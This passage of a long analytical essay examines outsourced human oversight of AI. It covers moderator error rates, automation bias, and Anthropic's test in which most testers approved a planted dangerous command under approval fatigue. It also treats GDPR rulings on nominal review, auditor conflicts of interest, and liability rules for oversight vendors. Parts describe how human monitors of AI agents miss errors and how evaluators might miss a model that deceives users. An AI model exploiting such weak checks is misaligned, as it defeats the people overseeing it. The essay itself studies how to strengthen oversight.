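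Even a moderator who met that target could make 22 mistakes in a shift of 440 items. Facebook's reviewers as a whole seem to have done worse. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that they made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases.

Overall accuracy is a poor target for catching rare mistakes. If one in 1,000 of the agent's dose changes is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is 99.9% accurate but catches no errors. A better measure is recall, the share of errors that the reviewer finds.

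The two measures can differ just as much in practice. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' posts had an accuracy of 98.9% and a recall of 0.15%. The recall figure is so low that it may partly reflect how YouTube counted. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found problems in the data of all eight platforms they examined. X, for instance, reported more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total.

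Competence also depends partly on experience, and a hirer can lose much of that experience by changing vendors. Sama and Telus each dismissed whole teams of moderators when their work for Meta ended. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish reports about their moderation, but it doesn't require them to say how long moderators stay in the job.

### Which languages do the reviewers know?

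The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains that the Act does require the largest platforms to describe their moderators' qualifications and languages at least every six months. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts the reviewers shared by Facebook and Instagram for the first half of 2025. It lists 635 for German and 343 for Italian, but only three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish.

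Three Latvian-speaking reviewers who each work 40 hours a week can't cover all 168 hours, so at some hours probably nobody on duty could read a threat in Latvian. Facebook has about 1.1 million monthly users in Latvia. Meta also had about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content, such as nudity, that can be reviewed without knowing the language. A reviewer who speaks English but not Irish can't understand a post in Irish, even though almost all Irish speakers also know English.

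*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares six companies and finds that the smaller platforms leave millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic also get far fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content.

The moderation workforce is shrinking. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in Meta's latest report. It also reports that TikTok's moderators fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 now, and that TikTok made 94.1% of its removals in the first half of 2026 without human review. These cuts don't necessarily leave reviewers with less time per case, because software may have taken over the easy ones. If it has, the cases that still reach a person are probably harder, and a minute may no longer be enough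 for them.

### How often do platforms reverse their decisions?

By February 2026, users had appealed against 165 million moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Over the same period, independent bodies that settle disputes outside court reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved, Pingen reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

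These percentages are a poor guide to the average decision, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored 786,034 posts after 2,253,559 appeals against removal, or 35%. But it removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in that period, so it restored only about 3% of what it took down, a rough figure because some of the appeals concerned earlier removals. The true error rate could be well above 3%, since many people never appeal, though Meta notes that not every restored post had been removed by mistake.

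The more relevant failure for an injured outsider is a dangerous post that stays up. When people complained that Facebook had wrongly left a post up, it reversed its decision in about 10% of cases. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes, reviewed 1,400 decisions by several platforms to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). People who go to the trouble of an outside appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so the 70% rate is no more typical than the 10% rate.

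None of these rates measures the human reviewers separately. Software alone made 81% of Facebook's removals in the first half of 2025. The Act requires platforms to publish error rates for their automated systems but not for their moderators.

### Does outsourcing itself make review worse?

The EU reports now count a platform's own moderators separately from those of outside firms, but they don't compare the two groups' error rates. Even if they did, a difference could come from the posts each group reviews. A platform might keep its hardest cases for its own staff and send vendors the routine ones, making the vendors look better than they are.

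Facebook users won 55% of their appeals over nudity but only 16% over violence and incitement. Software made 94% of the nudity removals and 11% of the violence and incitement removals. People may be better than software at this work, or removals of posts about violence may be easier to defend. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

A fair comparison of outsourced and in-house reviewers would give both groups the same posts, rules and time. The EU reports contain no such comparison, so the effect of outsourcing itself on accuracy is unknown. A short time limit or a bad screen would also make a company's own employees less accurate.

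### Why people miss an AI's mistakes

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, can affect even a reviewer who has enough time, because a confident suggestion changes how people look at the case. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people read the files of criminal defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that the score did not make their decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them.

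The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Many review tools also make correcting an output more work than approving it. If the reviewer in the running case could approve with one click but had to write an explanation for every rejection, the clinic chain had made the safer choice slower, and choosing it would make an hourly quota harder to meet.

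Automation bias varies in strength. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases, and the other in 3.9%. Committing to an answer first may have helped participants resist wrong recommendations, and most reviewers of AI outputs don't have to do this. The study measured only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they noticed something the AI had failed to mention.

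*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. The survey suggests that many participants in the earlier experiments had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly.

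Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers from an AI's errors, since a 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. The survey still matters for outsourcing, because a vendor's reviewer with two days' training and a quota probably has more in common with a crowd worker than with a pharmacist who could lose a licence.

### How often do users catch a dangerous command?

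Some of the clearest figures on human review come from AI agents that write and run code, because these agents often ask the user's permission before acting. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. People seem to read what they approve when requests are less frequent and more interesting.

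To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with the agent in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

The testers also got worse as they went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". At the running case's pace of 450 changes an hour, a reviewer would reach the fiftieth request in less than seven minutes.

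Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Planting known errors is still a much better test than counting approvals, and a hirer could easily test its vendor this way. A chain that had added a few tenfold doses to the review queue each week would have known long before the accident whether its reviewers were catching them.

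### Article 22 and the Uber drivers

For years, European data protection law has had to distinguish real human review from nominal review. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the company must then usually let the person ask for a human to intervene.

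If a person makes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply, so a company has a reason to put someone in front of an "approve" button. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 try to prevent this. They require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. These requirements expressly cover three of the four conditions and imply the fourth, time, since nobody can consider all the relevant data in a second. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

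The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. It said that its specialist risk team had examined the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the team's involvement was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers in person, and Uber hadn't explained what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

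The court therefore expected the company to supply evidence that the reviewers were informed and competent. This helps claimants, who seldom know what happened on a reviewer's screen. A hirer that outsources its review would need the same evidence from its vendor, and a contract that only requires "human review of each decision" may not produce any.

### When someone else's score is the decision

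A German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a low credit score for her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the bank couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

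Oversight vendors that rely on software should worry about the *SCHUFA* ruling. Suppose a hirer pays a vendor to watch an AI agent, and the vendor's program gives each proposed action a risk score. If the hirer's staff nearly always follow the score, the vendor may legally count as the decision-maker, whatever the contract calls its service. The ruling may also apply to the developer of an AI whose recommendations a deployer rarely questions, though the court was only asked about credit scores.

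Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim damages, including for distress, from a company whose breach of the regulation harmed them. If several companies are responsible for the same damage, each is liable to the injured person for all of it and can then recover a share from the others. If the clinic chain were in the EU, the patient could argue that an eight-second approval was not real human involvement, so the chain had let software alone make a decision based on health data. Article 22 restricts such decisions more tightly than other automated decisions. The patient would still have to prove that this breach caused the injury, and an ordinary negligence claim may be simpler.

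### Cigna's doctors

Human review can also be nominal when a company does it in-house. In March 2023, *ProPublica* and *The Capitol Forum* reported that doctors employed by the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had compared each diagnosis with the treatments that Cigna considered appropriate for it, and the doctors signed the resulting rejections in batches. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

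These reviewers were competent, qualified doctors, and on paper they had the authority to approve claims. But they lacked time, and they lacked information because they didn't open the patients' files. Cigna replied that the program was simple sorting software rather than AI, helped doctors get paid faster, and didn't deny anyone care because patients had already been treated. Reviewing claims after treatment reduces the harm, but it doesn't make the review any more real, and a patient could still get an unexpected bill.

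American courts had already dealt with a similar arrangement. From the late 1990s, many insurers used a program called Colossus to suggest how much to pay injured people. They described it as advisory because their claims adjusters could depart from its figures. Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026), by the personal injury lawyer Rick Wagner, explains that courts and litigants examined how insurers had built the program into their work and whether adjusters still had real discretion. State regulators also investigated Allstate's use of Colossus, and Allstate reached a settlement with many states.

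Wagner distinguishes a tool that assists a decision from one that replaces it. An assisting tool can become a replacement without anyone planning it, because a heavy workload or a performance target makes disagreeing with the software slow and professionally unrewarding. In his hypothetical case, a health insurer allows its adjusters to overrule an AI that flags suspicious claims, but requires them to document why each time and judges them on speed. He argues that the insurer is responsible for the resulting delays because it designed the arrangement.

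In the running case, the patient's lawyers should therefore ask for the reviewer's screen, the rejection rate, and any record of what happened to reviewers who rejected too many changes, as well as the time of the approval. A low rejection rate is weak evidence by itself, because a good agent makes few mistakes. It is much stronger evidence if later checks in the chain found errors that the reviewers had passed.

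### Does the law ask reviewers to do the impossible?

Some lawyers think that laws requiring human oversight, such as the EU's AI Act, demand something people can't do. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a regulator who orders people to do a task they can't do reliably is in effect ordering them to breach their duty. Attention declines when someone passively watches a system that nearly always works, so the reviewer is least alert when it fails. The reviewer then becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame for the failure, much like Elish's "moral crumple zone".

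Htin also describes tasks where more attention would not help. A hospital may buy an AI because it detects tumours from image patterns that no doctor can see. Asking a doctor to verify its findings by looking at the same image is then pointless, however much time the doctor has.

The evidence supports part of this. If paid testers who know they are being evaluated stop only about one in seven dangerous commands, a hirer shouldn't tell patients that having a person check each output will keep them safe. But this is evidence about one way of performing the duty more than about the duty itself. The testers saw a long series of nearly identical requests because somebody designed the task that way. Hirers also choose the quota, the screen and the training, or choose a vendor who does.

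Htin accepts this and wants courts to hold a deployer negligent if it puts a person in the loop without designing the work for human abilities. In one of his examples, a system makes judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score, so that the score can't influence it. Reviewers could also see how uncertain the AI is about each case and practise on examples where it has failed. In the running case, the reviewer could enter the expected dose before seeing the agent's proposal, and the software could request a second opinion whenever the two doses differed.

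Such precautions would often seem worth their cost under the Hand formula, the usual American test for negligence. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour and the chain allows a minute for each change instead of eight seconds. The extra 52 seconds cost about 43 cents. If an injury causes a loss of $3 million, the extra time is worthwhile when it prevents more than one such injury in every seven million changes.

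The calculation assumes that the reviewer would use the extra time well, but automation bias makes that uncertain. A simple program that blocks any tenfold increase until a pharmacist confirms it might cost less and catch more. If so, a careful chain would install it, and paying for human review instead would not excuse a chain that failed to.

It would probably be better to stop calling the doctor's glance at the tumour detector's output a safeguard. The hospital can instead test the AI on patients whose diagnoses it already knows, monitor its results over time, or order a biopsy before anyone operates. People can do all of these things competently without seeing what the AI detects.

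Who was at fault also affects which claims can succeed. If nobody could have done the reviewer's job properly at the pace the chain set, a court may find that the reviewer took reasonable care. Neither company would then be vicariously liable, because no employee would have been negligent. The patient would have to sue the chain for its own negligence in setting the quota, and could also sue the vendor for agreeing to supply a safety check it knew its staff could not perform.

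## Do paid overseers report what they find?

An overseer can have enough time and skill to find a fault and still not report it. In many kinds of auditing, the firm being audited chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Even without a bribe, an auditor may hold back because reporting too many faults may lose it the client and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones.

In the running case, suppose the agent's developer hired the external evaluator to get a result it could show the clinic chain. If the agent had failed, the developer would have lost a sale, and the evaluator might have lost a client. The oversight vendor's incentives are less clear, because the chain wants its reviewers to catch dangerous doses but also to meet the quota. A vendor whose staff often stop to report problems may therefore look worse than one whose staff don't.

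### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they choose and pay. The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for filing a false report, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

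Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. By random assignment, 240 kept the usual system and 233 got a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
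- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

Under the usual system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

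Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked some of the plants audited under the usual system. The auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the researchers found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the researchers found it.

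The new arrangement reduced that gap by about 80%, to roughly five points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement can't be due only to honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants with the new arrangement was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

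Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes caused the effect, because every plant in the treatment group got all four. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing, so something else that changed at that point could explain the jump.

They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with the rechecks. If nobody rechecked, auditors could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers. A government that copied only the central fund therefore could not count on the same result.

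### Factory audits for global brands

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met an international standard for working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) cite this case in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* to explain why brands need accurate audits of their suppliers. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, underpayment and blocked exits.

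The average audit found 6.5 violations. Audits found about 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand paid. This effect is much smaller than in Gujarat, possibly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably had little chance to shop around for a lenient auditor.

Audit teams found 4% fewer violations if one of their members had audited the factory before. They found about one more violation for every seven extra company courses their best-trained member had taken. A graduate degree made no clear difference. More experienced teams also found more violations, though each additional year helped less than the one before. All-male teams found fewer than all-female or mixed ones. Teams found only slightly more on unannounced visits than on announced ones, and the difference could be due to chance.

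Unlike in Gujarat, nobody went back to count the true number of violations, so a low count could mean a lax audit or a better factory. Short and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing audits of the same factory at different times. The auditing company also told them that it assigned staff mainly by language and availability. But if brands tended to make factories pay for audits once conditions had improved, the 8% difference would partly reflect real improvement. The company's managers said that brands didn't decide this way, but the researchers accept that they can't rule out hidden factors.

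### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but Moody's started charging the borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

While only Moody's charged bond issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging them, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The rise was small, but it saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices.

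These results show that payment affected the ratings, but they don't show that the ratings became less accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh before. In the more recent *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) compared three agencies paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, Egan-Jones, and found that neither way of paying consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, whereas Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

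Investors aren't neutral either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants' ratings were biased by their clients' financial positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. AI evaluation could have the same problem. An insurer that paid for a test might welcome a bad result because it would justify a higher premium, and a donor who fears AI might prefer to fund evaluators who find alarming results.

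### How AI evaluation compares

| | Usual audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits in Gujarat | Outside evaluation of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | The plant | The researchers, at random | Usually the developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer, donors or a government |
| Who controls access? | The plant, on dates arranged in advance | The same, but rechecks are unannounced | The developer |
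| Who sees the findings? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The developer, and the public after any redactions |
| Does anyone recheck? | Rarely | Yes, a random 20% of readings | Not routinely |

AI evaluation compares best on payment, since some evaluators take no fee from developers. But an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to test the next model before release, and losing that access could be as damaging as losing a paying client. Adan and colleagues distinguish a charity's grant from a developer's free credits because the developer can withdraw the credits whenever it chooses. They also think an independent evaluator must be able to repeat its tests and continue its work over time. By that standard, an evaluator that publishes one frank report and then can't test the next version is only partly independent.

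Developers also have a lot of influence over who tests their models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It had given testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. Results for an early version may not hold for the one people use. OpenAI has also written that outside teams apply their own methods, so testers have some freedom in how they test a model, but they have little say in whether they can test it before release.

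Evaluators can make any pressure on them easier to see. METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic produced in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix explaining the differences. It also promised another update if the final changes materially affected its opinions. Readers can therefore see whether METR softened its conclusions, but they can't check conclusions that depend on passages they aren't allowed to read.

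The biggest difference from the reformed audits in Gujarat is the lack of rechecks. OpenAI's four embedded assessors mostly study different questions, so they provide little check on one another.

Independence seems to be even rarer outside the leading developers. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about AI audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of a system work together, or how the system works with people and other systems. Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Only four of the 58 assessed oversight, meaning who has the authority to make or overrule a decision. The review is better evidence of what researchers had designed than of what companies now buy, because about two-thirds of the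 documents proposed an audit method without applying an existing one, and the search took place in November 2024, before the recent agreements with METR and others.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year. The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. An auditor can't have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and can't audit it for more than ten consecutive years. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

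These are sensible rules, but Gujarat's old system had a stricter limit on repeat audits and still produced many false reports. The Act doesn't provide for random assignment or for routine rechecks of a sample of findings, although the European Commission can investigate a platform itself. Repeating a random sample of the auditors' tests would be a good way to check how reliable these audits are.

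### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

The usual reply is that an evaluator has a strong reason to be honest, because credibility is its main asset and nobody will trust its other reports if it is caught hiding a serious problem. This is plausible for an organisation like METR, whose donors and readers have little use for a report they can't believe. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

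However, the value of a reputation depends on what the people choosing the evaluator want. Many plants in Gujarat wanted a passing report, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win business. A clinic chain that orders a test of an AI agent before deciding whether to buy it has a reason to want accurate results, but a developer that needs a certificate to complete the sale may not.

Reputation also works only if mistakes are discovered. When a certified factory burns down, people ask who certified it. If an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model doesn't deceive its users, the error could go unnoticed for years, especially if most of the evidence is confidential.

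An evaluator with many clients depends less on any one of them, but even that may not be enough to make it report what it finds. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000. That was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a very important client for the Houston partners who handled the account. Andersen collapsed in 2002 after Enron's accounting fraud came to light. AI evaluators have a harder problem because only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so offending even one can mean losing a large share of their potential clients.

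On the other hand, advanced AI has few evaluators, and other researchers read their reports closely. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have better incentives, but they think recent American history shows that these incentives aren't enough without a regulator.

Repeated dealings between an evaluator and a developer can help oversight as well as harm it. A returning evaluator learns where to look, and the developer may trust it with more sensitive material. Short and colleagues found that returning auditors reported fewer violations, but the difference was only 4%, and an AI company's systems take much longer to understand than a garment factory. Replacing the whole evaluation team every year would probably do more harm than good. Replacing a few members at a time might be a reasonable compromise.

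### How far the results carry over to AI

Pollution is fairly easy to recheck because there is a legal limit, and two competent people who sample the same chimney should get similar readings. AI evaluators have no settled methods for some of the most serious risks, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree. If an evaluator's pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, it might learn to predict the other's opinion instead of forming its own. The accuracy scores of content moderators have the same problem.

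Vague standards could make the conflict of interest worse. An auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading just under the limit knew it was false, but an AI evaluator can change "unsafe" to "needs further study" without feeling that it has lied. The problem found in Gujarat may therefore carry over to AI better than the solution does. However, the 29-point gap in Gujarat is not evidence of how often AI evaluators mislead anyone.

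Much outsourced oversight does have right and wrong answers, though, such as whether a prescribed dose is ten times too high. The clinic chain could pay a pharmacist to recheck a random sample of approvals within days, and pay the vendor partly based on how many errors its reviewers caught. Another firm could recheck the simpler parts of an external evaluator's work, such as whether it ran all the tests it listed.

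Random assignment would be harder to copy for AI. The Gujarat experiment had dozens of audit firms that all measured the same pollutants, whereas few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and they specialise in different risks. A regulator could instead choose a suitable evaluator from an approved list and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. Developers would then no longer control selection or payment, but the law would still have to require them to give the evaluator access.

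Honest reports also do little unless someone has the power to act on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits. It usually reserved such severe penalties for the worst polluters, and those were the plants that reduced their pollution. Plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear and hardly reduced their pollution, even though their auditors were now reporting it more accurately.

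## Which liability rule would lead a hirer to buy real oversight?

A company may ignore even an honest report of a fault if fixing the fault would cost more than leaving it. The same reasoning applies to buying oversight. Real review costs more than nominal review, so a hirer that thinks only about money will buy real review if the extra cost is lower than the damages it expects to avoid.

Suppose real review would cost the clinic chain in the running case $400,000 a year more than nominal review, and would cut the yearly chance of the $3 million loss from 20% to 5%. The expected loss would then fall from $600,000 a year to $150,000, a saving of $450,000, which is $50,000 more than the extra cost. But the chain will count only the part of that saving it keeps, which depends on its contracts and insurance as well as on the court.

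### How contracts move the loss

A court decides what each company owes the patient, and the contract between the companies determines who ultimately bears the cost. Indemnities and caps move the loss between the companies but don't reduce what the patient can claim.

In the running case, the chain pays the patient $3 million and recovers $250,000 from the vendor. Real review saves the chain $412,500 a year in damages and saves the vendor the other $37,500, so the vendor should be willing to provide it for slightly less than the extra $400,000 it costs. An indemnity needn't weaken the chain's incentive to buy real review, as long as the vendor's price reflects its own savings.

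Oversight vendors seldom publish their terms. National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) reports that 88% of companies that sell AI cap their liability, often at the customer's monthly subscription fee, and only 17% promise that their product complies with regulations. The article doesn't name the study behind these figures, and terms for human review may differ.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing liability between companies that supply and use AI. A&O Shearman warns that this can leave some of them in a "squeezed middle", owing their customers more than they can recover from their suppliers. A clinic chain is especially exposed, because English law prevents it from limiting its liability for injuring a patient through negligence, while its vendor can negotiate a cap.

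An indemnity can also protect the vendor, but more often the company with more bargaining power makes the other promise to pay. Most US states restrict such clauses in construction contracts, so that a general contractor can't make a subcontractor pay for the general contractor's own negligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) includes a similar protection against AI contracts that force others to indemnify.

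### Insurance and AI exclusions

Insurance makes the patient more likely to be paid, but it can remove the chain's reason to be careful. Suppose the chain's policy covers everything above the first $500,000 of a loss, and the insurer charges the same premium whatever kind of review the chain buys. Real review then saves the chain only $75,000 a year. The incentive returns if the insurer can recognise real review and lowers the premium by the $375,000 a year it expects such review to save it.

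Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. It applies to claims arising from any use of AI and to claims about inadequate AI policies or training.

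An exclusion like Berkley's could leave an oversight vendor with almost no cover, because everything its reviewers check comes from an AI. The vendor could argue that the patient's injury arose from a human mistake, but American courts often read "arising out of" broadly. In England, if the vendor became insolvent, the patient could claim directly from its insurer under the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010, but the policy's terms, including any exclusion, would still apply.

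A rich chain that loses its insurance has a stronger reason to buy real review, because it would have to pay the $3 million in damages itself. A small clinic with $1 million in assets would go bankrupt, and the patient would collect only part of the damages.

### Why a vendor with little money buys too little care

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this difficulty in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause treats any loss larger than its assets as equal to its assets. It therefore takes too little care, takes on too much risky work and has less reason to buy insurance.

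If only the vendor is liable in the running case, it can lose at most $500,000. Real review reduces the chance of that loss by 15 percentage points, which is worth $75,000 a year to the vendor. It won't spend $400,000 to save $75,000, so it chooses nominal review. It would need assets of about $2.7 million for real review to pay for itself.

Shavell found that a negligence rule does somewhat better here than liability without fault. A careful vendor owes nothing, so real review removes its whole 20% risk of having to pay, not just 15 points of it. If courts could always recognise nominal review, the vendor would save $100,000 a year by providing real review, but it would still need assets of $2 million, four times what it has, for the saving to cover the cost.

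The poor vendor can also undercut a richer competitor. A vendor with $3 million has to budget $400,000 a year for extra review and $150,000 for the remaining expected damages. The poor vendor does only nominal review and expects to pay $100,000 in damages, so it can charge $450,000 a year less. A hirer that isn't liable itself has good reason to accept the lower price.

Some evidence suggests that companies respond to liability in this way. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied US industries where workers' exposure to hazards could lead to large claims many years later. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small companies in the US economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Other changes in those industries could account for part of the increase.

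### What changes when the hirer has to pay

In *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), the legal scholar Alan Sykes examined when it matters whether the law holds a worker or the business they act for liable. If the worker can pay and the two can bargain easily, the choice matters little, because they can shift the loss by contract to whichever of them can bear it better. The choice matters much more when the worker can't pay. Making the business liable then forces it to take the whole loss into account, but whether this leads to more care depends on how well the business can observe what the worker does.

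The same reasoning applies to a hirer and its vendor. A chain that is liable for the full $3 million saves $450,000 a year in damages through real review and pays $400,000 for it, a net gain of $50,000. But the vendor could take the extra money and go on approving changes in eight seconds, so the chain gains only if checking the vendor's work costs less than $50,000 a year.

It probably can in this case. Suppose reviewers with enough time catch 80% of dangerous doses and hurried ones catch 20%, which would explain why real review cuts the risk to a quarter. If the chain secretly adds 20 dangerous doses to the queue, real review should catch about 16 and nominal review about four, a difference too large to be luck. A pharmacist who spent ten hours a week preparing these tests and making sure no planted dose reached a patient would cost $36,400 a year at $70 an hour.

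The chain could then pay the extra $400,000 only if the reviewers caught at least 12 of the 20 planted doses. This would probably do more for patients than a larger indemnity, because the vendor can afford to lose a fee. The vendor might learn to recognise the planted doses, so the chain would have to keep changing them. Other kinds of oversight are much harder to test. For example, nobody can cheaply plant a new form of deception in an advanced AI model to see whether an evaluator notices it.

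### Evidence from polluting subsidiaries

No study seems to have measured whether holding hirers liable improves outsourced oversight of AI, and few studies have tested vicarious liability directly in any setting. The closest good evidence may be about parent companies and their subsidiaries.

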